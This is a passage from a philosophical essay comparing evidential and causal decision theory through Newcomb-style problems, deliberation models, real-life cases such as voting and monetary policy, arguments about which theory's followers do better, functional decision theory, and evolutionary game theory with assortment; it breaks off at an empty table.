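Bas van Fraassen questioned the first step by imagining a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed replied that the agent then chooses only whether to try to smoke, and *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz's commentary on Ahmed's 2014 book, endorses this reply. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try. Eells and Sober later defended EDT in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* without Eells's earlier assumption that the common cause screens off its effects from each other.

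### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey gave a version of the defence that does not rely on common causes. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. She should therefore judge her options as she expects to judge them once she has decided. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to her when she assumes she has decided to perform it.

To apply this test, the agent has to distinguish deciding from doing. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about decisions, and that if her hand slipped at the last moment, the slip would tell her nothing about the forecast. The values are then:

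| Assumed decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| To take one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| To take both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on either assumption, so it is the only ratifiable act. However, ratifiability is an addition to EDT. Before she has decided, one-boxing still has the higher evidential value, so plain EDT recommends it.

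Schwarz's commentary raises a related difficulty for Ahmed's suggestion that an agent who decides to smoke learns about her desire by doing so. If she is certain that she will smoke, the information comes too late to help, and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. Allowing for the possibility that she fails to act on her decision keeps the values defined, but this helps only if the predictor tracks decisions rather than acts.

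Jeffrey eventually stopped regarding Newcomb problems as genuine decision problems. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) quotes Jeffrey's 2004 remark that they are "like Escher's famous staircase". Slezak takes this to mean that such problems are impossible, even though we can find no flaw in any one part.

### Deliberation as a process

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in detail how deliberation gives an agent the self-knowledge she needs. Brian Skyrms tried to model this process. His agent assigns probability p to taking both boxes. While one act has the higher evidential value, she grows more confident that she will perform it. If h stayed fixed at a high value, she would become sure that she would one-box.

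Skyrms gave the tickle defence a better chance by assuming that h shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. Suppose h = 3.2p(1 − p), which is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. With the usual prizes, she leans towards one-boxing until p has fallen to about 0.03%, where h is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If p fell any further, two-boxing would look better and p would rise again, so she stays nearly certain that she will one-box but never fully decides. She becomes sure of two-boxing only if she was more than 99.97% sure of it at the start. Self-knowledge therefore fails to bring EDT into line with CDT, even in a model where the correlation disappears when she is certain of either act.

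Eells answered in 1984 with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to decide, which keeps them from getting stuck. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that an agent's urgency is not part of her preferences about outcomes, so Eells had in effect invented a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead an agent to take both boxes.

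In Huttegger's model, h depends on how much the agent has learned about herself, not on how close she is to a decision. The probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing converge as she reflects, and once they are equal they stay equal. Suppose h starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. With the usual prizes, one-boxing looks better for nine rounds. After the tenth, h is about 0.0008, and she starts to lean towards two-boxing. Skyrms's agent stops thinking when the two acts are equally good, although her choice is still evidence about the box. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop there, and a little more reflection would lead her towards two-boxing.

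As Huttegger notes, the correlation doesn't need to vanish. In the notation used here, h only has to fall below the payoff ratio. If the agent learns nothing new from reflection after the fifth round, h stays at 0.025. The agent then leaves a small prize of $1,000 but takes one of $30,000.

Even complete success in Newcomb's problem would not make the two theories equivalent. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, in which Tereza learns that Death will come for her tomorrow, in whichever city he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1. Neither act is ratifiable under CDT, because deciding on either city makes the other look safer. A deliberating follower of CDT ends up undecided, with about a 47% probability of fleeing. Under EDT, staying is worth 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and fleeing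 is worth 9 − 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | flee), so she stays if the two probabilities add up to more than 0.9.

In Newcomb's problem, the choice depends on the *difference* between two such probabilities, which reflection removes. In Death in Damascus, it depends on their *sum*, which stays the same if the probabilities move towards each other at the same speed. If Tereza thinks that Death is 99% accurate, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99 and add up to 1 however long she reflects, so she decides to stay. Khan shows that other paths could lead to the causal answer, but only if her reflection and the growth of her confidence proceed at exactly the right relative speeds.

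### Which predictors self-knowledge defeats

Huttegger's model shows what happens if reflection uncovers whatever the forecast depends on, but it does not show that reflection will do so. Lewis accepted in 1981 that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but asked why decision theory should apply only to them. A partly rational agent may be unable to tell how strong her desires are, or something other than her beliefs and desires may influence her choice. Huttegger replies that every decision theory, including CDT, is demanding to use, and that we should compare the theories at their best.

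This reply is fair if the aim is to compare ideals, but it doesn't help an agent who has to choose today. Nor is it clear that an ideal agent needs to know her desires. Schwarz points out that decision theory only requires an agent to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, which she could do reliably without knowing what they are. In his revised smoking case, a gene causes cancer and also a desire so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know this, and she cannot tell by introspection how much she wants to smoke. She knows that everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would show her that she lacks it. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, but if it is, the tickle defence fails there.

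Huttegger concedes that the correlation can survive when the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides. In his view, such an agent does not see herself as acting with "integrity", because she believes that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts affects her choice.

But a predictor can also succeed by following the agent's reasoning, without exploiting anything of that kind. Suppose it has simulated her whole deliberation. She may know every belief and desire behind it and still not know how it will come out, just as we can know two long numbers without knowing their product. An ideal reasoner would see the result at once, but then she would have nothing left to deliberate about. Until a real agent finishes deliberating, her one-boxing would be evidence that the simulation one-boxed too. Second thoughts don't break this correlation,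 because the simulation included them. The LessWrong post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* points out that in a prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy, the copy acts on whatever reasons the agent acts on.

So whether the tickle defence works depends on what the predictor uses:

| Basis of the forecast | Can the agent know it before she chooses? | Her own h |
|---|---|---|
| Her group, an earlier choice or an urge she can feel | Yes | Close to zero if she knows it well enough |
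| A motive or brain state she cannot observe | Only in part | Smaller than in the population, but often above zero |
| A copy or simulation of her reasoning | Only by finishing the reasoning | Stays high until she decides |

An agent might instead believe that she can choose in a way no predictor could foresee. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow credits Reuben Stern with showing that EDT recommends two-boxing to such an agent. Stern concludes that the two camps really disagree about the nature of choice. Gallow rejects this, because CDT recommends two-boxing whether or not the choice is predictable.

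### Proposed real cases

In the same collection, José Luis Bermúdez argues that EDT and CDT agree in realistic cases, because the agent can first obtain the available information about what was predicted. Whether she can do so depends on where the correlation comes from.

*Egan and Agents* discusses the philosopher Huw Price's example of a chocolate lover who gets migraines. Doctors discover that a bodily state preceding a migraine makes people eat chocolate, and that the chocolate does not cause the migraine. The state works by producing a craving. A patient who notices the craving already has evidence that a migraine is coming, and eating the chocolate adds no further evidence, so she can eat it under either theory. Medical cases of this kind are poor examples of a conflict between the theories unless the cause works through a desire that the patient cannot detect.

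Gallow reports Ahmed's suggestion that people who vote for the sake of the result face a Newcomb problem at every election. One person's vote almost never decides the outcome, but it is evidence that similar people are voting too. In an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a victory for the voter's candidate is worth 200 more to her than a defeat, and voting itself makes her worse off by 1. She puts the chance that a single vote decides the election at about 1 in 10,000, so the expected causal benefit is only about 0.02, and under CDT she should stay at home. Under EDT she should vote if victory is over half a percentage point more likely given that she votes than given that she doesn't. That is plausible in a close race if, as the exercise supposes, between 1% and 2% of the candidate's supporters will decide as she does for the same reasons.

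The voter's decision correlates with those of similar supporters because they share circumstances and reasoning. She can take her party loyalty, her habits and the weather into account beforehand, which screens off the part of the correlation that comes from them. She can't know in advance how people like her will weigh the remaining considerations, and her own decision is a sample of that. A single sample matters only when she has little other evidence. Suppose 15,000 supporters resemble her, and she initially thinks that any turnout among them is equally likely. By Laplace's rule, she should expect 10,000 of them to vote if she votes and 5,000 if she does not. If she had first seen how 1,000 other people like her decided, her own choice would change her forecast by only about 15 votes. Voting is therefore a real Newcomb problem for someone who knows little about similar voters, but good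 polling can nearly remove the correlation.

According to Schwarz's commentary, dilemmas between similar players are the only realistic cases that Ahmed's book accepts. If two players tend to match because both are generous, each can ask herself how generous she is, and her choice then adds little evidence about what the other will do. If they match because they reason alike, the correlation lasts until they decide. Jeffrey thought that deliberation would remove even this correlation, because once a prisoner knows her own decision, she knows nearly as much about the other's choice as she will after acting. That is true, but before she decides, her partner is still more likely to cooperate on the supposition that she will. It is less clear whether ordinary people are similar enough for this to hold. Close copies would be, but the strangers in the small-talk experiment probably were not.

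**Expectations of government policy.** Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". Roman Frydman and colleagues had drawn a similar comparison in 1982. Rational expectations, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* explains, is the assumption that people tend to use all the available information that matters to their economic decisions, including what they know about government policy, and try not to repeat their mistakes. Broome's example is a government that can expand the money supply or hold it steady:

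| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds steady | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Government expands | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

Expanding is better in each column, so CDT recommends it. But if the public usually foresees the policy, expansion will probably bring inflation and holding steady will probably change nothing, so EDT recommends holding steady. If we value the four outcomes at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the payoff ratio is 0.5, and EDT recommends holding steady only if the public is right more than 75% of the time.

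The public's forecast might depend on published data, past policy and the government's known aims. The government knows all of these, and it can also ask people what they expect. If it learns from a survey that the public expects no expansion, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the public expects, and EDT recommends expanding, as CDT does. The two theories still conflict only if the government cannot measure expectations well and the public has worked out how officials will eventually reason. Real governments also face the public again the next year. Expanding now can cause people to expect another expansion, which gives even a follower of CDT a reason not to expand.

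These cases partly support the view in Briggs's abstract *Real-Life Newcomb Problems* that real conflicts are rare and often avoidable. One way to avoid them is to add what the agent knows, or could easily find out, to the description of the problem. This works well for cravings and for expectations that someone can measure, but less well when similar people reason in parallel.

It should also be possible to create a conflict on purpose. Schwarz notes in a commentary that an agent only needs to believe that someone has predicted her choice, and he proposes a way to produce that belief. She swallows a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows her a transparent box with $10 and an opaque one, and says that she took the pill and faced the same choice yesterday. The opaque box contains $1,000 if she took only that box yesterday, and otherwise nothing.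 Whatever she gets goes to her favourite charity. Remembering yesterday's choice would screen off the correlation, but the pill would have kept her from forming the memory. Schwarz thinks that many people, after watching others go through the procedure, would be more than 80% confident that the story was true. If such a person also expected her choices on the two days to match 90% of the time, given that the story was true, her h would be at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The payoff ratio is only 0.01, so she should leave the $10 under EDT and take it under CDT.

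## Judging a decision theory by how well its followers do

When an agent's self-knowledge does not screen off the correlation, EDT and CDT still differ on what she should do. One way to choose between them is to compare how well their followers do. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers leave with far more money on average than two-boxers. By 1981, Lewis reported, one-boxers were taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

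### The argument and the causal reply

It is tempting to argue that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest average return, and that in Newcomb's problem this is one-boxing. But Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, points out that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. The average return on an act is its evidential value, and followers of CDT deny that rational agents maximise evidential value. He therefore states the argument as an inference to the best explanation:

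1. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT are richer on average than followers of CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.

Followers of CDT accept the first premise and reject the second. On their account, most one-boxers got rich because the million was already there when they chose, and most two-boxers never had a chance at it. This reply goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Wells illustrates it with an observer who looks only at eye colour, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes and leaving it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box and other people tend to two-box, the one-boxers will be richer, although each of them gave up $1,000.

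Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, make the reply by comparing people whose boxes have the same contents. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers whether the box is empty or full. One-boxers are ahead overall only because more of them face a full box. Neal imagines the same taunt in the smoking lesion case, where a healthy non-smoker asks a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own.

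The eye-colour case shows that the people who end up richer need not be the more rational ones, but EDT doesn't go wrong in it. People know their own eye colour, which screens off the correlation, so EDT recommends two-boxing there too. The observer also pays people for something that has nothing to do with their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards people for how they reach decisions. Schwarz's example is a dinner where guests who have endorsed CDT get a five-star menu and guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. But Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is fair, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money, whatever her reasons. Whether they are right depends on what the predictor bases its forecast on, which could be eye colour as well as reasoning.

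Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, denies that two-boxers always lack the opportunity to get the million. In Ahmed (2019), *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Jones can press button M or button O. Pressing O pays $1,000. A chip in his brain detects a pattern that always occurs shortly before someone chooses M and sometimes occurs before someone chooses O. If the pattern occurs, a man called Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones presses O, Black does nothing, and Jones gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones still had an opportunity to get the million, because he could have pressed M, and Black's system left him no opportunity to press M without getting it.

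A follower of CDT can reply that Jones had no opportunity to press M when he chose, because the pattern was absent. The argument also works only if the predictor never fails to predict one-boxing. If Black's chip failed one time in ten, Jones could press M and get nothing, and Ahmed's second step would fail.

### A case with equal opportunities

Wells accepts that results sometimes reflect rationality, provided everyone has had the same opportunities. He looks for a case that meets this condition and in which EDT and CDT still lead people to act differently.

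A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, and she gets the same contents either way. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box, and sets a light as follows:

| Contents | Forecast | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | She takes it for free | On |
| Cheque | She buys it | On or off, by a second coin toss |
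| Invoice | She takes it for free | On or off, by a second coin toss |
| Invoice | She buys it | Off |

She may look at the light before choosing. If she would rather choose without looking, she has to pay a fee of $2,000.

Paying $3,000 for a free box looks absurd, but EDT recommends it to anyone who has seen the light. Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and the light is on. If she buys, the predictor expected her to, and the light would then be on only if the box held the cheque. She gains $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that instead, and the chance of a cheque is only two in three. The evidential values are:

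| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Before she sees the light, her choice is not evidence about the contents, because the coin and the forecast are independent. The light depends on both, so once she knows whether it is on, the forecast is evidence about the coin, and her choice is evidence about the forecast.

A follower of EDT can work out in advance that if she looks, she will buy the box and lose $2,000 on average, whereas if she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average. So she pays the fee. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The odds on the coin are the same for everybody, so Wells concludes that the followers of EDT are poorer because they choose badly.

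With these sums, the predictor has to be right about 97% of the time, and Wells uses 99% in his calculations. The predictor can be less accurate if the box costs less. At 90% accuracy, for example, the behaviour is the same with a price of $2,000 and a fee of $1,000.

An evidentialist might answer that she does worse only because she cannot commit herself in advance. If she could commit at the start to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would tell her to do so, and she would do as well as anyone. Wells replies that followers of CDT cannot commit themselves either and still do better.

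Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer despite equal opportunities. He finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He divides the example partly because the two agents start with different evidence, since one expects to buy the box if she looks and the other expects not to. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this objection, although they reject EDT.

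Dividing people by whether they saw the light on or off helps EDT, because buyers do better in both groups. Among people who saw it on, buyers gain $3,000 and non-buyers gain $2,667 on average. Among people who saw it off, buyers lose less than non-buyers. Buyers do worse overall because the light is on for only a quarter of them, compared with three quarters of the people who take the box for free. The roles are reversed from Newcomb's problem, where the causalist divides people by the contents of the box and the evidentialist looks at the overall average. Here the evidentialist divides people by the light, and the causalist looks at the overall average. The causalist can do this consistently, because she still does $3,000 better in each group when people are divided by the contents of the box.

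Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that Ahmed's complaint about different evidence would also undermine the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT expects a full box and a follower of CDT expects an empty one. If different beliefs make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't use the comparison in Newcomb's problem either.

Weatherson also offers a case that avoids the complaint. A player sees a fair coin land and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin hears her and guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. After heads, Up is better whatever the demon does. After tails, her average payoffs are:

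| | Demon expected Up after tails | Demon expected Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| She announces Up | 34 | 40 |
| She announces Down | 22 | 44 |

If she follows EDT, she compares 34 with 44 and announces Down. Versions of CDT differ here because neither act dominates. The version defended by J. Dmitri Gallow compares the sums of the rows, 74 and 66, and recommends Up. An EDT follower's announcement therefore reveals to the demon how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always announces Up, so the demon has to guess how the coin landed. After heads, she gets 400 if it guesses wrong, and her overall average is 127.

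If that 400 were less than 60, EDT would have the higher average. Yet the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when the 400 is unavailable. Weatherson concludes that such comparisons can show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, but that a defender of EDT cannot use them to settle what to do now.

The case that Isaacs and Levinstein prefer needs no predictor. John's captors will torture him if a coin has landed tails. Twice, a light flashes red or green, and each time it has a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red, and he then forgets the round. He is sure that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. If he pays, seeing red is weaker evidence of tails, and in one version of the case his probability of torture is about 87% instead of 90%. Under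 EDT, he should therefore pay if he cares enough about the difference. But half of payers and half of non-payers are tortured, and the payers have less money.

### What happens if everyone follows the same theory

People in these disputes seldom say exactly what they mean by a decision theory doing well. Sjölander proposes scoring a theory d by the average payoff that would result if a policymaker made everyone follow it, perhaps through education. This score, written E(U(d)), differs from the average payoff of the people who already follow d, because those people may be unusual in other ways.

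The model of Newcomb's problem has an equation for each of these variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| G | Other facts the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education | Causes outside the model |
| D | The agent's decision theory | G |
| M | Her beliefs about how acts and payoffs are related | G and D |
| Y | The prediction | G and D |
| A | Her act | D, M and G |
| U | Her payoff | A and Y |

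Each equation except the one for U also has a random term. Making everyone follow a theory replaces only the equation for D.

Sjölander first proves some general results, assuming that agents have correct beliefs about whatever they must calculate to follow their theory, and that a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it leads to. If everyone's beliefs about the population are correct, all followers of EDT choose the same act, and so do all followers of CDT. A theory that makes everyone perform act a then scores E(U | do(a)). Followers of CDT choose the act that maximises this quantity, so CDT scores at least as well as EDT or any other theory that gives everyone the same act.

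Theories that recommend different acts to different people can do better. Under Sjölander's "personal decision theory", each agent maximises her own payoff from an act instead of the population's average. If smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, everyone smokes under CDT and 60% benefit, while under personal decision theory only the 60% smoke, so everyone benefits. Personal decision theory scores highest of all theories under the two assumptions, but to follow it, each agent must know exactly how an act would turn out for her.

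Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption. The predictor might notice eye movements, body language or brain activity that depend on which theory the agent follows. Her theory then affects her payoff by influencing the prediction, and not only by influencing what she does.

To see which theory scores higher, let e be the probability that the predictor would expect one-boxing if everyone followed EDT, and let c be the same probability if everyone followed CDT. Followers of CDT take both boxes. Suppose for now that followers of EDT take one. Then

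E(U(CDT)) = s + cL

E(U(EDT)) = eL

The difference e − c is the disposition effect, Δ. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

E(U(EDT)) − E(U(CDT)) = ΔL − s.

EDT does better than CDT when Δ is larger than s/L, and worse when Δ is smaller. Personal decision theory scores the same as CDT if the predictor treats the two alike, because taking the second box adds s for every individual.

Sjölander's appendix gives the condition for followers of EDT to one-box as h > s/L, which was derived earlier for the hit-rate difference h. The condition on Δ has the same right-hand side, but it determines whether making them one-box leaves them better off. If h is below s/L, both theories lead to two-boxing, and they score the same provided that the predictor treats theories alike when they recommend the same act.

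Followers of EDT get h from the actual population, which includes both one-boxers and two-boxers. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would two-box, so there would be no two-boxers to compare with. Sjölander admits "a touch of circularity" here and answers that the beliefs come first and cause the acts. That removes the paradox, but an agent who knew that everyone had received the same training would have to get her h from somewhere else.

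A theory that tells people to choose at random can beat both. Suppose s is $100,000 and L is $1,000,000, and that if people two-box with probability p, the predictor expects two-boxing with probability p². Always one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Two-boxing 5% of the time pays an average of 0.05 × $100,000 + 0.9975 × $1,000,000 = $1,002,500, because a small chance of two-boxing hardly affects the prediction.

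### Why a large h can go with a Δ of zero

A predictor who uses only age, sex and education may be quite accurate, because people of different ages and backgrounds tend to choose differently. But teaching someone EDT does not change her age, sex or past education, so if the predictor applies the same rule as before, Δ is zero. It would also be zero for the predictor in the last section who knew only which of two groups people belonged to.

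Suppose the small prize is $100,000 and the large one $1,000,000, a payoff ratio of 0.1. Half the population has a degree. Among graduates, 70% follow EDT and 30% follow CDT; among everyone else, 30% follow EDT and 70% follow CDT. The predictor expects graduates to one-box and everyone else to two-box. Participants know how accurate the predictor is but not that it bases its predictions on degrees.

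The million is there for 70% of one-boxers and 30% of two-boxers, so h is 0.4 and followers of EDT take one box. They average $700,000. Followers of CDT take both boxes and average $300,000 + $100,000 = $400,000. A one-boxer can cite this difference as an argument for EDT.

Suppose that a policymaker makes everyone follow EDT before the predictor sees them. Half of them have degrees, so half find the million, and the average is $500,000. If the policymaker makes everyone follow CDT instead, half still find the million, everyone also takes the small prize, and the average is $600,000. Although the existing followers of EDT are on average $300,000 richer than the followers of CDT, making everyone follow EDT would leave people on average $100,000 poorer than making everyone follow CDT.

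The result changes if the predictor can sometimes tell which theory a person follows. Suppose that it also has a brain scan that reveals the theory for some share of people, chosen at random, and that it uses degrees for the rest:

| Share the scan works for | h | Δ | Average if all follow EDT | Average if all follow CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.05 | $525,000 | $575,000 |
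| 10% | 0.46 | 0.10 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.20 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | $750,000 | $350,000 |

In every row h is well above 0.1, so EDT recommends one-boxing throughout. Having everyone follow EDT makes people richer on average only if the scan works for more than 10% of them. With the usual $1,000, the threshold would be one person in 1,000.

The experiments in which strangers forecast each other's cooperation estimate h but not Δ. In the small-talk experiment, for instance, a predictor could have used the neighbourhoods where students grew up, which a later lesson in decision theory would not change. To measure Δ for Newcomb's problem, experimenters would have to teach EDT to a random half of the participants and CDT to the other half before letting the predictor examine them.

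Neal describes a lesion that works in a similar way. It causes cancer and inclines people towards a decision rule such as CDT. Everyone knows that smoking is harmless. Everyone also wants to smoke, so an agent can't tell from that desire whether they have the lesion. Followers of CDT smoke and die of cancer more often than followers of EDT. But converting the whole population to EDT would stop people smoking without preventing any cancers, because it wouldn't remove anyone's lesion.

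The number of people the policymaker converts also matters. In Neal's "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It estimates from a sample what share of potential participants would one-box, and fills the box if the share is above half. Suppose an agent knows that the share is either 80% or 20%, thinks these equally likely and regards herself as typical. The million is 80% likely to be there if she one-boxes and 20% likely if she two-boxes, so her h is 0.6. Converting her alone would have almost no effect on the forecast, so Δ for a single person is about zero. Converting everyone before the predictor takes its sample would determine the forecast, so Δ would be 1. Sjölander's model treats agents as independent, so it does not distinguish converting one person from converting everyone.

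### The best disposition and the best act

A follower of CDT can accept all of Sjölander's calculation and still take both boxes. The calculation ranks dispositions that an agent might acquire before the prediction, but in Newcomb's problem she chooses an act after it. If she were deciding which theory to adopt, she would calculate E(U(d)) herself, because adopting a theory is an act and can have effects like any other.

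Suppose she hears about the predictor a week in advance, and a training course would turn her into a one-boxer and raise the probability of the million from 10% to 90%. Her Δ is 0.8, so with the usual prizes the course is worth $800,000 − $1,000 = $799,000 to her, and under CDT she should take it. If someone offers her the course after the predictor has filled the boxes, she should refuse, because it can no longer affect the prediction and would only make her leave $1,000 behind. According to a review of Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, causalists concede that an agent may rationally turn herself into a one-boxer before the prediction, but still hold that one-boxing is an irrational choice.

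Yudkowsky and Soares use the same contrast to distinguish the predictor from the lesion. A follower of CDT would commit in advance to taking one box, but not to abstaining from smoking, because that commitment would not lower her risk of cancer. In the terms used here, Δ is positive for a predictor who reads her reasoning and zero for the lesion, even if h is the same in both cases.

EDT, like CDT, sometimes recommends that people stop following it, so this apparent defect is not unique to CDT. In Wells's case, a follower of EDT who could make herself follow CDT from the start would do so. Wells counts this against EDT, because the agent expects to stay rational, keep her values and lose no information. An evidentialist can make much the same complaint about CDT in Newcomb's problem. Causalists reply that the predictor pays people in advance for being one-boxers, so the disposition to one-box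 can be worth having for the payment even though the acts it leads to are not worth doing.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation between disposition and act. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if the sum had a different answer, both would show it. Similarly, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the agent's reasoning, the forecast would have been different if she had reasoned to a different conclusion, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem she smokes, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning.

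*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the difference using causal models. EDT conditions on the act, and CDT intervenes on it. FDT intervenes one step earlier, on the rule that produces the act, so it also counts the rule's effects on the prediction. FDT also uses a broader notion of cause, in which changing the agent's rule changes the choice of anyone who runs the same procedure.

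By this reasoning, FDT should not recommend one-boxing just because h is large. A forecast based on age, sex and education would have been the same whatever the agent's procedure concluded, so she should take both boxes. Like Sjölander's measure, FDT's recommendation depends on whether the agent's way of deciding makes a difference to the forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they also say nobody has yet defined fairness precisely. A policy that does well on average can still do badly in a particular case. In one of their examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000, and he starts it only if he predicts she will pay. Suppose he wrongly expects payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of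 paying costs $1,000, so under FDT she refuses, even when the program is already running and she knows the blackmailer has misjudged her. Refusing then costs her $1,000,000, whereas under either EDT or CDT she would pay the $1,000.

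## Natural selection when like meets like

Followers of CDT can accept that one-boxers are richer and still deny that they choose well. Under natural selection, however, a behaviour becomes more common when the individuals who behave that way leave more offspring than average, whether the behaviour causes their success or is only correlated with it. If evolving populations come to behave as EDT recommends, this might seem to support EDT.

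Evolutionary game theory studies such populations using games in which individuals inherit their strategies instead of choosing them. The payoffs are in fitness, here the expected number of offspring. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1994) showed that the right way to calculate a strategy's fitness depends on how individuals come to meet, and that when like tends to meet like, the right calculation is the one EDT uses.

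### Random pairing

Skyrms used the payoffs of the similar-player dilemma discussed earlier:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's fitness | 0.9 | 0 |
| Defector's fitness | 1 | 0.6 |

Let p be the share of cooperators in a large population. If individuals pair at random, everyone has the same chance p of meeting a cooperator, so

F(cooperate) = 0.9p

F(defect) = 1 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p

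Defectors are fitter whatever p is. In the version of replicator dynamics with separate generations, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. If 90% of individuals cooperate, cooperators have a fitness of 0.81, defectors have 0.96 and the average is 0.825. The next generation then contains 0.9 × 0.81 / 0.825 = 88.4% cooperators. Their share falls to 43% after nine generations and less than 0.1% after 13. Over the same period, natural selection lowers the population's average fitness from 0.825 to 0.6.

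In general, if w(A, B) is the fitness that strategy A earns against strategy B, then with random pairing

F(A) = Σ P(B) × w(A, B).

The probabilities are the same for every strategy, as they are for every act in CDT's formula. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms 2002) calls this the Savage expectation, after the statistician Leonard Savage, whose decision theory also weights outcomes by unconditional probabilities. A dominated strategy can never have the highest fitness by this formula.

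### Assortment

Now suppose that individuals with the same strategy meet more often than chance would bring about. A cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator is then higher than a defector's, and we have to use a different probability for each strategy:

F(A) = Σ P(B | A) × w(A, B).

This is Jeffrey's formula for evidential value, with fitness in place of utility. Here P(B | A) is the share of A-players whose partners play B, rather than anyone's degree of belief.

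If assortment is perfect, cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors only defectors, so their fitnesses are 0.9 and 0.6. The ratio of cooperators to defectors grows by half in each generation. Cooperators who start as 1% of the population are in the majority after 12 generations, and they eventually replace the defectors. Skyrms proved more generally that a strictly dominated strategy can win if encounters are correlated, and that a strictly efficient strategy must win if the correlation is perfect. A strategy is strictly efficient if it does better against itself than any other strategy does against itself.

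Most real assortment would be partial. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, by D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), gives the formula with which Skyrms modelled it:

P(A | A) = P(A) + e × (1 − P(A)).

Pairing is random if e is 0, and assortment is perfect if e is 1. With only two strategies, e is simply the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chance of meeting a cooperator:

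P(C | C) − P(C | D) = [p + e(1 − p)] − (1 − e)p = e.

It therefore corresponds to the hit-rate difference h. If e stays constant over the generations, the prisoner's dilemma above turns out as follows:

| Assortment e | What happens |
|---|---|
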